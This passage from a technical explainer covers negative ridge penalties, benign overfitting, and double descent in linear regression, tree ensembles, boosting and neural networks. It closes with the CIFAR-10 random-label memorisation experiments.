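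The sign of the best penalty also depends on the sample size. With 100 examples and the same features, the best explicit penalty is about +7. An implicit penalty of 10 hardly shrinks a coefficient that 100 examples support, while the weak features must absorb noise from ten times as many examples. In simulations by Kobak and colleagues, larger samples also required more features for the best penalty to be negative.

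Those simulations used 64 examples and features that were all slightly correlated with one another and all had the same effect on the output. The signal had ten times the variance of the noise. Beyond about 600 features the best λ was negative, and at 1,000 features it was −150. These correlations create one shared direction with a variance of 101, which carries the whole signal, and leave 999 directions with a variance of 1. The best penalty for the shared direction alone would be about 10, and the other directions together act as a penalty of about 999. The best λ is much closer to zero than the difference of −989 because weak directions with a variance of 1 pass much more of the memorised noise into new predictions than those with a variance of 0.001. According to the standard large-sample formula, using −150 instead of zero reduces the test error by only about 1 per cent.

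Kobak and colleagues also found a negative optimum with real images. They converted 64 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into 2,000 random features each and used ridge regression to predict the digit's value. In 20 of 100 random training sets, the error blew up at some λ between −100 and 0. Averaged over the other 80, the best λ was about −80. So a negative penalty that works for one sample of 64 images can ruin the predictions from another.

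### Where the signal has to lie

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out when the best penalty is negative, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. They describe the features by their principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated, each with a variance and a true coefficient. They proved that raising the penalty λ always lowers the variance of the predictions, while its effect on bias depends on whether the directions with more variance also have the larger coefficients.

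| Squared coefficients | Effect of a small positive penalty on bias | Best penalty when noise is low |
|---|---|---|
| Larger in high-variance directions | Raises it | Negative |
| Unrelated to variance | Almost none | Noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient |
| Smaller in high-variance directions | Lowers it | Positive, even without noise |

The formula in the middle row gave 125 for the 500 features. In the first row, the penalty reduces variance but increases bias, so the best penalty becomes positive once there is enough noise.

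The noise level at which a negative penalty stops helping depends on the number of features per example. Suppose a quarter of the directions have five times the variance and five times the squared coefficient of the others. With two features per example, Wu and Xu's formula for the slope of the error at λ = 0 favours a negative penalty only if the signal's variance is more than about 45 times that of the noise. With ten features per example, the signal's variance needs to be only about 4.2 times that of the noise. The extra features increase the implicit penalty, so a negative penalty has more to offset. Wu and Xu proved that the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than examples.

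They also showed that a negative penalty is a crude remedy because it is still the same in every direction. Making the penalty on each direction inversely proportional to that direction's expected squared coefficient gives a lower error than any uniform penalty, even a negative one. The best strength of this weighted penalty is the noise variance, which is positive. But the weights depend on the true coefficients, so Wu and Xu suggest approximating the weights by a power of each direction's variance and choosing the power by cross-validation. In their experiments, such weights often beat the uniform penalty.

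### Test data from a different source

Patil, Du and Tibshirani, in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, extended these results for test data from the same source as the training data. They replaced the strict ordering of coefficients with a weaker condition that weighs the signal's overall alignment against the noise. In one case that meets this condition, half the signal is in the strongest direction and half in the weakest, the noise variance is 0.01, and there are many more features than examples. The best penalty in this case is negative.

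They then consider test data from a different source. In the simplest case, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. If the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the best penalty doesn't change, so an engineer can tune it on data from the original source. If they do have a preferred direction, the best penalty can be negative even when all the training features have equal variance. In the noiseless case with more features than examples, this happens when the test inputs vary more along the direction of the signal than in the average direction. The exact fit shrinks the signal, and the new inputs magnify the resulting error.

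The relation between the features and the outcome can also differ between training and test data. Suppose that each true coefficient is twice as large in the test data as in the training data. With 100 examples of a feature with variance 1, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by 100/(100 + λ), so λ = −50 doubles it. A negative penalty can then be best even with more examples than features, which is impossible when training and test data come from the same distribution.

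An experiment on MNIST removed digits from the test set but left the training set unchanged. The best penalty, measured per example, was 1.03 for the full test set, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. These values were found by comparing predictions with the test answers, and the paper offers no method for choosing the penalty when outputs from the new source are unavailable, as they usually are.

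Patil and colleagues proved that, even when the data source changes, the error never rises as examples are added, provided the best penalty is used at each sample size and negative values are allowed. The result holds in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. With a fixed positive penalty and equal-variance features, by contrast, the bias alone first rises and then falls as the number of features per example grows.

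### Undoing a penalty that is too strong

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, propose a related method for models that are already regularised too much. They start from a fixed positive penalty τ and search for the best adjustment to it, up or down. According to their formula, a small cut in the penalty reduces bias by more than it raises variance when τ times a suitable average of the squared coefficients over directions exceeds the noise variance per example.

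They choose the adjustment by estimating the error from the training data. The estimate is the average squared training error plus a correction for flexibility, which is twice the noise variance times the model's effective number of parameters, divided by n, so the method requires the noise variance. In a simulation with low noise and most of the signal in low-variance directions, it cut the squared error from 0.0603 to 0.0305, against 0.0300 for the best possible adjustment. With more noise it gave no improvement. In tests on real input data with artificial outputs, it cut the root-mean-square error by 7 to 50 per cent.

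These results do not support negative penalties in the sense used so far, because the method's total penalty stays above zero. The competing method could only raise the penalty above τ, so it could not correct a τ that was too large. Ordinary ridge regression, tuned over all positive values, could reach the same solutions. Kim and Oh tried truly negative totals in one experiment with 12 features. The test error was 0.1477 at λ = 0.05, 0.1499 at zero, 0.1521 at −0.0053 and 0.4768 at −0.018, close to the point where the solution breaks down. A small positive penalty was best, as Wu and Xu's theorem for models with fewer features than examples would predict. The method is useful when the default penalty is too high, and the gains depend on how bad the default is.

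### When fitting noise does no harm

Weak features can absorb noise at little cost, as in the invented example, but some sets of features do this much better than others. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found conditions under which the minimum-norm solution fits noisy data exactly and its test error still approaches the noise floor. The conditions concern the list of variances along the principal directions, v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. Two measures describe the tail of this list, meaning everything after the first k directions:

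r_k = (sum of the tail) / (largest variance in the tail)

R_k = (sum of the tail)² / (sum of the squared variances in the tail)

Bartlett and colleagues call them effective ranks. Both equal the number of directions in the tail if all their variances are equal, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The directions up to k* are strong enough for the model to learn them, and the rest serve to absorb noise. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows, all of these ratios go to zero:

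- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small enough for the signal to survive the implicit penalty.
- k*/n, so that the model estimates few coefficients relative to its sample.
- n/R_k*, so that many more than n weak directions share the noise.

The noise adds an excess risk of roughly σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*), up to a constant factor, and Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form.

The earlier example extends to a benign case. Let one direction have variance 1, and let n² weak directions have equal variances that add up to √n. At n = 100 this gives 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, as before, and at n = 10,000 it gives 100 million with variance 0.000001. Here r₀/n is about 1/√n, k* is 1 and R_k* is n², so r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero as n grows. With a noise variance of 4 and a true coefficient of 1, the excess risk of the exact fit is about 0.08 at n = 100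 and 0.0009 at n = 10,000.

The list 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fails because k*/n never approaches zero. After the first 100 directions, the sum of the tail is about 100 times its largest member, and in general the effective rank r_k is close to k. A tail with an effective rank of n therefore starts about n directions down the list.

The exact fit also fails when the features have equal variances and far outnumber the examples, because r₀ is then larger than n. This happened in the 500-feature regression with 50 examples, where the exact fit picked up little noise but missed most of the signal.

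Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, added an explicit penalty to the analysis. Let S be the sum of the variances after the first k directions. Up to constant factors, the excess risk has these parts:

- Shrinkage of the strong directions: ((λ + S)/n)² times the sum of β²/v over them, where β is each direction's true coefficient.
- Signal in the weak directions, which the model misses: the sum of vβ² over them.
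- Noise: σ² times k/n + n(sum of v² over the weak directions)/(λ + S)².

The explicit penalty λ and the weak directions affect the error only through λ + S and the sum of v². Lowering λ reduces λ + S but increases the noise term. A negative λ therefore helps when S alone penalises the strong directions too much and the weak variances are so small and numerous that the noise term hardly matters.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar et al., 2022) sorts models that fit noisy training data exactly into three classes by how their test error behaves as the sample grows. Benign fits approach the noise floor, tempered fits settle at a finite error above it, and the error of catastrophic fits grows without limit. For the minimum-norm solution in linear regression, the class depends on how fast the variances of the data's principal components fall.

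| Variance of direction i | Class | Test error of the exact fit for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/(i log² i) | Benign | σ² |
| 1/i² | Tempered | 2σ² |
| e⁻ⁱ | Catastrophic | About nσ² |

When the variances fall as 1/iᵃ, with *a* greater than 1, the test error is *a* times σ². In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) mention a tempered method outside linear regression that copies the output of the nearest training example. Its error ends up at about twice the lowest possible, much as Geman and colleagues calculated in 1992.

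An explicit penalty has a lasting effect in the tempered class, because more data alone does not bring the exact fit down to the noise floor. With variances of 1/i² and 10,000 examples, a ridge penalty of 1 reduces the contribution of noise to the test error from 2σ² to about 1.008σ². In the benign class, the exact fit reaches the noise floor without a penalty, so a penalty can only speed up the approach to it. The classes describe behaviour as the sample size goes to infinity, so 64 rats are not enough to determine which class the gene data belong to.

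### Predictions that overshoot the training labels

If a negative penalty helps, the best model goes past an exact fit, and its predictions on the training data are larger than the labels. Ranade and Sahai constructed an extreme case of this and called it benign misfitting. They illustrate it with noisy sensors. Suppose that 10,000 sensors respond to the same quantity, each adding its own noise with variance 9. The sensitivity and sign of each sensor's response are unknown, and the typical squared sensitivity is 1. The only training example is a set of readings taken when the quantity was known to be 1.

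We can estimate the quantity from new readings by multiplying each one by the same sensor's reference reading and averaging the 10,000 products. The noise in the new readings is independent of the noise in the reference readings, so it averages out, and the mean squared error is about 0.01. But if we apply the rule to the reference readings, it multiplies each sensor's noise by itself, and the average is about 1 + 9 = 10 instead of 1. Scaling the rule down by a factor of 10 would fit the reference exactly but make every new prediction ten times too small, with a mean squared error of about 0.81.

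The full model has n training examples, each with a spike component along one informative direction and a nuisance part spread over d other directions. The spike direction has variance γ, and each nuisance direction has variance 1. The label is the spike component divided by √γ, with no noise. In every training example the spike component is √γ, so the label is 1. The training nuisance parts all have squared length d and are exactly perpendicular to one another. In test examples both parts vary at random.

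The best predictor that is a weighted sum of the training inputs gives them all equal weight. Let c be the fraction of the spike that such a predictor recovers, so that c = 1 is ideal. Its errors are

test error = (1 − c)² + c²d/(γ²n)

prediction on every training example = c(1 + d/(γn))

An exact fit requires the second line to equal 1. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 500, the bracket is 2, so c = 0.5. The test error is then 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The table compares the exact fit with the value of c that minimises the test error.

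| Examples | Test error, exact fit | Test error, best predictor | Best predictor's output on training examples (label = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.943 | 0.250 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.048 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 0.2525 | 0.0099 | 1.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | 1.10 |

With only about 15 examples, the best predictor matches the test error that the exact fit reaches with 500. Its squared training error is then more than 600, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Ranade and Sahai prove that when the number of examples n is well above d/γ² and well below d/γ (here 5 and 500), any weighted sum of the training inputs with a low test error must have a very large training error.

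The mechanism is the same as in the gene data. The nuisance directions add an implicit penalty of 50,000, and the best explicit penalty is −49,500 at every sample size, which leaves a total of 500. Here the negative penalty only multiplies the exact fit by a constant, because all the nuisance directions are equivalent. With several informative directions of different strengths, a negative penalty would not be the same as multiplying the fit by a constant.

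Ordinary training can reach these solutions with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example instead of after the whole data set. With 100 examples and a large step size, Ranade and Sahai's formulas give a test error of about 0.067 after one pass, close to the best possible 0.048, and a training error of about 24. The step size works only because every example in the first pass is new. Each time an example is repeated, the update multiplies the model's error on it by about −9, and performance on new data gets worse.

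Several assumptions make the effect this strong. The informative direction must be much stronger than any single nuisance direction, but its position must be unknown, and the nuisance directions must be so numerous that together they dominate each example. If γ were below 1, the best penalty would be positive. The labels also have no noise, and the predictor has to be linear. Ranade and Sahai describe a non-linear method that predicts well without a large training error. Treating the nuisance parts as exactly perpendicular is a simplification, but Ranade and Sahai report in a companion paper that the gap between the two sample sizes and the large training error remain when training and test data come from the same normal distribution. The leftover nuisance part makes the predictor more sensitive to deliberate perturbation than its test error suggests.

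Choosing a model by training error would select the exact fit here, even though another predictor does far better on new data. Testing on held-out examples would show the difference, but only if the search includes predictors beyond the exact fit. Patil and colleagues note that most software for tuning ridge regression considers only positive penalties. If the best penalty in a search is the smallest one tried, a lower one, possibly zero or negative, may therefore do better.

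## The MNIST experiments that named double descent, and the dispute over counting parameters

The name "double descent" comes from experiments that Belkin and colleagues published in 2019, in which they kept the sample fixed and increased the size of the model. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, along with other images, speech recordings and newsgroup posts. They found curves of the same shape for random features, small neural networks and collections of decision trees. Other researchers have since questioned whether the horizontal axis of these curves measures a single thing, and whether the curves conflict with the classical account.

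### Ten thousand digits and a growing number of features

The clearest experiment used random Fourier features. Each feature is the sine and cosine of a weighted sum of an image's pixel values, with a random weight for each pixel. These weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the coefficients that combine the features into ten outputs, one for each digit. The model is therefore a linear regression on N features, and N can be as large as computing power allows. When there were more features than examples, Belkin and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution.

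The experiment used 10,000 training digits. As the number of features, N, grew, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every training example. At the peak, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again, ending below its lowest point before the peak. Each of the ten outputs has its own N coefficients, so the model had 100,000 parameters at the peak. This matches the rule that the threshold for fitting every example comes where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of outputs.

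As N goes to infinity, the minimum-norm solution approaches a kernel machine, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input with each training example. The kernel machine has infinitely many features, but finding it only requires solving a finite system of linear equations. It had lower test error than any finite model, although it fitted the training data exactly and had no regularisation penalty.

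### Smoother exact fits in a larger class

Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness. As in the 500-feature regression, the only exact fit at the threshold needs large coefficients. A larger class of functions contains many exact fits, some much smoother, and the minimum-norm rule selects a smooth one.

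They illustrated this with ten data points with a single input variable. Each feature was zero up to a random point and a sloping straight line after it. With 40 features, the exact fit was jagged and its coefficients had a norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the fit looked smooth and the norm was about 159. This norm is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients, multiplied by √N, where N is the number of features. Without the scaling, splitting a coefficient of 2 equally among four identical features would halve the norm without changing the fit. On MNIST, the norm was also largest at N = 10,000 and fell as features were added.

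They also proved a theorem for data without noise. Suppose that the true function h* belongs to the infinite-feature class and that the inputs fall at random in a d-dimensional cube. With high probability, any exact fit h from that class then differs from h* by less than

A e^(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) × (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

everywhere in the cube, where A and B are constants. The exact fit with the smallest norm has the smallest bound, which supports the preference for small norms. But the theorem says little about the digits. With 784 pixels, (n/log n)^(1/d) is only about 1.01 at 10,000 examples, so more data hardly tighten the bound. The case for smoothness on MNIST rests on the measured errors.

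### Networks, forests and boosting

In the neural-network experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The threshold, examples times classes, was 40,000 parameters, which a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs reaches at about 50 hidden units. The test error peaked there and then fell. Because small networks often get stuck during training, the researchers started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one. Above the threshold, they started from random weights. When they started every network from random weights, the results varied more but the peak remained visible.

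A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some value. Each end point, or leaf, predicts the average output of the training examples that reach it. More leaves allow a closer fit, and about 2,000 were enough to fit 10,000 digits exactly. A single tree cannot usefully grow beyond that, so Belkin and colleagues averaged up to 20 full-sized trees. The trees differed because each considered a random selection of pixels at every split. The test error peaked with one full-sized tree and fell as they added more.

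Boosting builds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Belkin and colleagues used trees with at most ten leaves and added 85 per cent of each tree's correction, so the model quickly fitted the training data. They then averaged several boosted models and again saw a peak followed by a second descent. When they added only 10 per cent of each correction, a common form of regularisation, the peak was less apparent.

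### Why the peak was easy to miss

Belkin and colleagues suggest that the peak attracted little attention before partly because of regularisation. Statisticians who use flexible models almost always smooth them, which can stop the models from fitting the data exactly and flatten the peak. People who train neural networks usually stop when the error on held-out data no longer improves, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few model sizes can miss it and conclude that bigger models are simply better.

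Many ImageNet classifiers of the time had too few parameters to reach the threshold, where a model can fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve described these classifiers better. A constraint that limits variance would still have been useful for them, even though they were very large.

The peak was known before the MNIST experiments. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace the peak for minimum-norm regression to a 1989 paper on learning Boolean functions by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier. They also note that statisticians already called plots of error against the number of features "feature curves". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites work by Opper and colleagues from 1989 and 1990, LeCun and colleagues from 1991 and Bös and colleagues from 1993. The older literature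 called the effect "peaking", and much of it varied the number of examples for a fixed model, as in the 500-feature regression.

*Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to 51 evenly spaced values of the smooth function tanh(10x). The largest error falls at first and then rises, because the polynomials swing wildly between the sample points near the two ends, an effect known since 1901. The second descent comes at degrees above 50, where many polynomials fit the points exactly. The data contain no noise, so the peak comes entirely from the mismatch between the polynomials and the function.

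### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-ran the 2019 experiments on trees, boosting and random features. They argue that each curve comes from making the model bigger in two different ways, one after the other, and that the second descent starts at the switch between them.

This is easiest to see with trees. In the first half of the curve, one tree gains leaves, and in the second, the tree size stays fixed while the number of trees grows. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. For any fixed number of trees, the error either fell and then rose as the trees gained leaves, or fell and levelled off. For any fixed tree size, the error fell and levelled off as they added trees. Neither produced double descent. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees at a smaller tree size. Boosting behaved the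 same way, with the number of boosting rounds in place of tree size.

Curth and colleagues proved that, in the regression on random features, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds the n directions in feature space that the n training inputs span, without using the outputs. The second runs ordinary least squares on those directions. Increasing the number of features, N, therefore changes the model in two ways. Up to N = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and new features only improve the directions.

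Limiting the least-squares step to the directions along which the inputs vary most separates the two effects. With the number of extra features fixed, the error followed a U-shape as the number of directions grew. With the number of directions fixed, the error only fell as features were added. Increasing the two numbers in turn produced curves with several peaks. Some models that showed a second descent never fitted their training data exactly, so the second descent does not require interpolation.

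The objection is stronger for trees and boosting than for regression. Belkin and colleagues chose when to stop growing one tree and start averaging. In regression, the change happens automatically at N = n, so someone who keeps adding features and trains by gradient descent from zero will reach the peak without deciding to switch.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues then replaced the number of parameters with a measure of how far a model averages out its training data. All the models in question predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ, where the weights depend on the input x. For a chosen set of inputs, the effective number of parameters is

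p = n × (average over those inputs of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²)

For example, a nearest-neighbour predictor that averages the k closest of 100 examples gives each of those k a weight of 1/k. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so the effective number of parameters is p = 100/k. That is 100 when the predictor copies the closest example, 25 when it averages four, and one when it averages all 100.

The same arithmetic applies to trees. A tree with one training example in each leaf copies one training output, so p = n. If we average 20 such trees and each picks a different example for a new input, each example gets a weight of 1/20 and p falls to n/20. Real trees sometimes pick the same example, so the drop is smaller. But at a training input, every tree returns that example's own output, so p stays at n however many trees there are. Curth and colleagues therefore measure p on new inputs, whereas statisticians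 had traditionally measured it on the training inputs.

For linear regression with features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues' variance formulas give p directly. The table shows it for 500 examples.

| Features | p on training inputs | p on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 450 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 550 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 56 |

On new inputs, a model with 1,000 features uses as many effective parameters as one with 250, and a model with 5,000 uses far fewer. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-ran the MNIST experiments: the number of effective parameters, p, rose up to the switch and never rose after it. When they plotted test error against p, the second descent folded back over the first, and the points lay on ordinary U-shaped curves. Adding trees or extra features made these curves lower and flatter.

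They also conclude that much of classical statistics could not have revealed a second descent, because it judged a method by its error on new outputs at the same training inputs. By that standard, as in Geman and colleagues' calculation, the error of an exact fit is twice the noise variance, whatever the size of the model.

### Does the new axis settle the matter?

The U-shape is less surprising than it looks, because p is closely related to variance. If the noise in the outputs has variance σ² and the weights do not depend on the outputs, noise contributes exactly σ²p/n to the variance of the predictions. Sorting models by p therefore sorts them by how much noise gets into their predictions, which puts the models at the peak on the far right. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such a measure rules out double descent by construction.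 This is a little too strong, since p ignores bias and two models with the same p can have very different errors. Still, the plot is not an independent test of the classical account.

The measure is still useful. You can compute it without outputs for the new inputs, and Curth and colleagues used it to choose settings for boosted models that all had zero training error, though they describe that result as anecdotal.

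Allerbo and Schön propose a measure of complexity based on what a model could express instead of what it has learned. A model turns each input into a list of features, and the measure is one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the lists for two different inputs. It ranges from 0, when all the lists are parallel and the model can hardly treat inputs differently, to 1, when the lists are perpendicular and the model can fit each input separately. For networks and boosting, whose features change during training, Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduce the error more.

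They repeated the 2019 experiments and also tried boosting with trees of increasing depth. The table shows whether a second descent appears on each axis.

| Model | Number of parameters or tree depth | Effective parameters, Curth and colleagues | Feature similarity, Allerbo and Schön |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random forest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boosting | Yes | No | No |
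| Network with one hidden layer | Yes | Not studied | No |

Adding trees to a forest moves the two measures in opposite directions. It lowers the first, because the predictions depend less on any single training output, and raises the second, because the forest can distinguish more inputs. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "complexity" should mean, which experiments cannot settle.

Allerbo and Schön also question the MNIST network. In their re-run, the second descent began exactly where the initialisation changed from reused weights to random ones, so they suspect the change caused it. The 2019 run with random weights throughout counts against this. So does their own experiment on colour photographs, in which all the networks started from random weights and the error still peaked as hidden units were added.

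### Preferences instead of restrictions

Wilson accepts the measured curves but denies that explaining them requires a new theory. Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not forbid the others. Choosing a low-degree polynomial rules out high powers of x entirely. A soft bias allows a high-degree polynomial but adds a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, such as γʲ times the square of the coefficient on xʲ, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a unit coefficient for x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a unit constant term, so the model relies on high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

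Wilson tested this on three simulated problems of varying complexity, averaging 100 fits at each sample size. A 15th-degree polynomial with the growing penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty fitted structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise exactly. With a penalty of the right shape, there was therefore no need to choose the size of the model. Wu and Xu's weighted ridge penalty works on a similar principle.

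The formal part of the case is a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, assign each possible predictor h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For an error measure between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the prior P gives more weight to predictors with shorter descriptions, a predictor that can be described in C bits has log(1/P(h)) of at most about C log 2 + 2 log C. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a trained network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, because random labels do not compress. Its bound exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. The same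 architecture can therefore have a guarantee when trained on real labels but not when trained on random ones. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the classification error of an image network with millions of parameters.

On this view, double descent occurs because models past the threshold become more compressible as they grow. Wilson points out that the number of directions in which the data firmly determine the parameters rises up to the threshold and then falls, in both a linear model and a deep network.

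The bound applies once someone has found a compressible predictor with a low training error. It doesn't explain why training a larger network should produce one, which Wilson calls an open question. One suggestion is that good solutions in large networks occupy a much greater volume of parameter space than bad ones, so training is more likely to find them. Wilson also accepts that deep networks differ from other models in some respects, such as learning their own features. The case against new theory is therefore convincing for polynomials and linear models, but for networks it shows only that old theory is compatible with the results, not that it predicts them.

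### The price of relying on one fitted model

A more recent account comes from universal compression, the study of how to encode data efficiently without knowing the source that produced them. Prediction and compression are linked because a model that gives probability q to the correct answer can encode that answer in −log q units. This quantity is also a standard test loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, prove that the excess test loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four terms:

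- A term for the mismatch between the true source and the closest source that the model can represent.
- The unavoidable cost of not knowing which source in the model's class produced the data.
- The extra cost of the prior weights chosen for the sources in the class.
- The extra cost of predicting with one fitted model instead of averaging over all plausible models, weighted by how well they explain the data.

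The second term never decreases as the class grows, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel attribute the peak largely to the fourth term. A fair coin toss shows how large this term can be. Suppose a few chance observations lead one fitted model to give heads a probability of 0.99 and another to give tails a probability of 0.99. Each has an average loss of about 2.31. Averaging their predictions gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and reduces the loss to 0.69.

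One experiment trained image classifiers on random labels. Such labels can't be predicted from the images, so the best possible loss with ten classes is log 10, or 2.303. Near the interpolation threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, while an approximate average over plausible networks had a loss of 2.303. Another experiment repeated the forest test on 10,000 MNIST digits. The forest's loss peaked at the threshold, where an average over many sampled tree models had a much lower loss.

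These results support the explanation without proving it. The bound is only an upper limit, and Cheng and Spiegel do not estimate its terms separately for the networks. Their averaging method is approximate, and the tree comparison falls outside the theorem. But the finding fits well with the effective-parameter count, since adding trees to a forest is also a form of averaging and lowers both p and the error.

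### A peak from one setting

These objections undermine the use of the raw parameter count as a measure of complexity, along with the claims that the second descent depends on an exact fit and that the whole pattern was discovered in the deep-learning era. They do not affect the proofs for linear regression or the measured errors. Very large models that fitted the digits exactly still predicted better than the best small ones.

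For boosting, it was unclear until recently whether a double descent peak could occur without a switch between two ways of growing the model. Boosting software first reduces each feature to a limited number of possible cut points, mainly to save time. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (Kanoh, 2026) found a peak by varying the total number of cut points while keeping the depth of the trees, the number of trees and the learning rate fixed. More cut points give the trees more possible regions to choose from, much as more random features do in regression.

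The main tests used 1,000 training examples of Californian house prices with eight features, and trees that made two successive splits. Each tree can combine cut points on at most two features, so M cut points allow roughly 1 + M + 0.44M² independent patterns, which reaches 1,000 at M = 47. The error peaked near that value. The peak came at fewer cut points with deeper trees and at more with larger samples. Scrambling some of the training outputs made the peak higher but left it in about the same place. Three widely used boosting libraries all produced a peak, and so did tests on 18 data sets. Across those data sets, the median rise in error before the peak was 0.40, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

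A random forest, which averages its trees, kept improving as the number of cut points grew. Boosting also had no pronounced peak early in training. One emerged as training continued for up to a million rounds, so stopping early would hide it, as Belkin and colleagues had suggested for networks.

Curth and colleagues' measure would probably fold this curve as well, since the peak comes from sensitivity to noise. For someone choosing a model, the curve's shape on a particular axis matters less than how sensitive the error is to each setting. In their experiments, the number of leaves, boosting rounds or fitted directions needed careful tuning when there was one tree, one boosted model or few extra features. The choice mattered less as they added trees, boosted models or features, because averaging or the extra features already suppressed the noise that a tighter limit would have kept out.

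## Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels

Deep image classifiers are harder to analyse than regressions or forests because training changes every layer at once and no formula gives the test error, so researchers have to measure it. Many have used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They often replace some of the training labels with wrong ones, so that they know how much noise the data contain and can check how much of it a network has memorised.

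### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. The labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted all 50,000 random labels with the same training settings used for the true labels. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The network's accuracy on the test images was 9.78 per cent, no better than guessing.

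The networks in these tests had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, and the interpolation threshold, estimated as examples times classes, is 500,000. Zhang and colleagues proved that far fewer can be enough, since a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The first d weights project the examples onto a line where no two of them coincide. Each of the n hidden units outputs zero up to its own starting point on that line and rises linearly after it, and the starting points alternate with the examples. From left to right, each unit affects only the next example and later ones, so its output weight can correct the error on the next example without changing the output for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, this takes about 103,000 weights.

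On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of 1.28 million random labels, although it had far fewer than the 1.28 billion parameters that the rule requires. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, which is easier than matching a thousand outputs exactly. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to a deep classifier's threshold.

### What weight decay and augmentation added

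Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the true labels, with and without the usual regularisers. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent. The augmentation was random cropping, which trains the network on shifted pieces of each picture. Every network in the table fitted at least 99.8 per cent of its training labels.

| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
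|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet (an older convolutional design) | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Cropping added between 3 and 4 percentage points of test accuracy. Weight decay added at most 1.6, and in two of the six comparisons the network did slightly better without it, though by less than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. The architecture mattered much more. Without any regularisation, Inception beat a fully connected network of similar size by 33 points.

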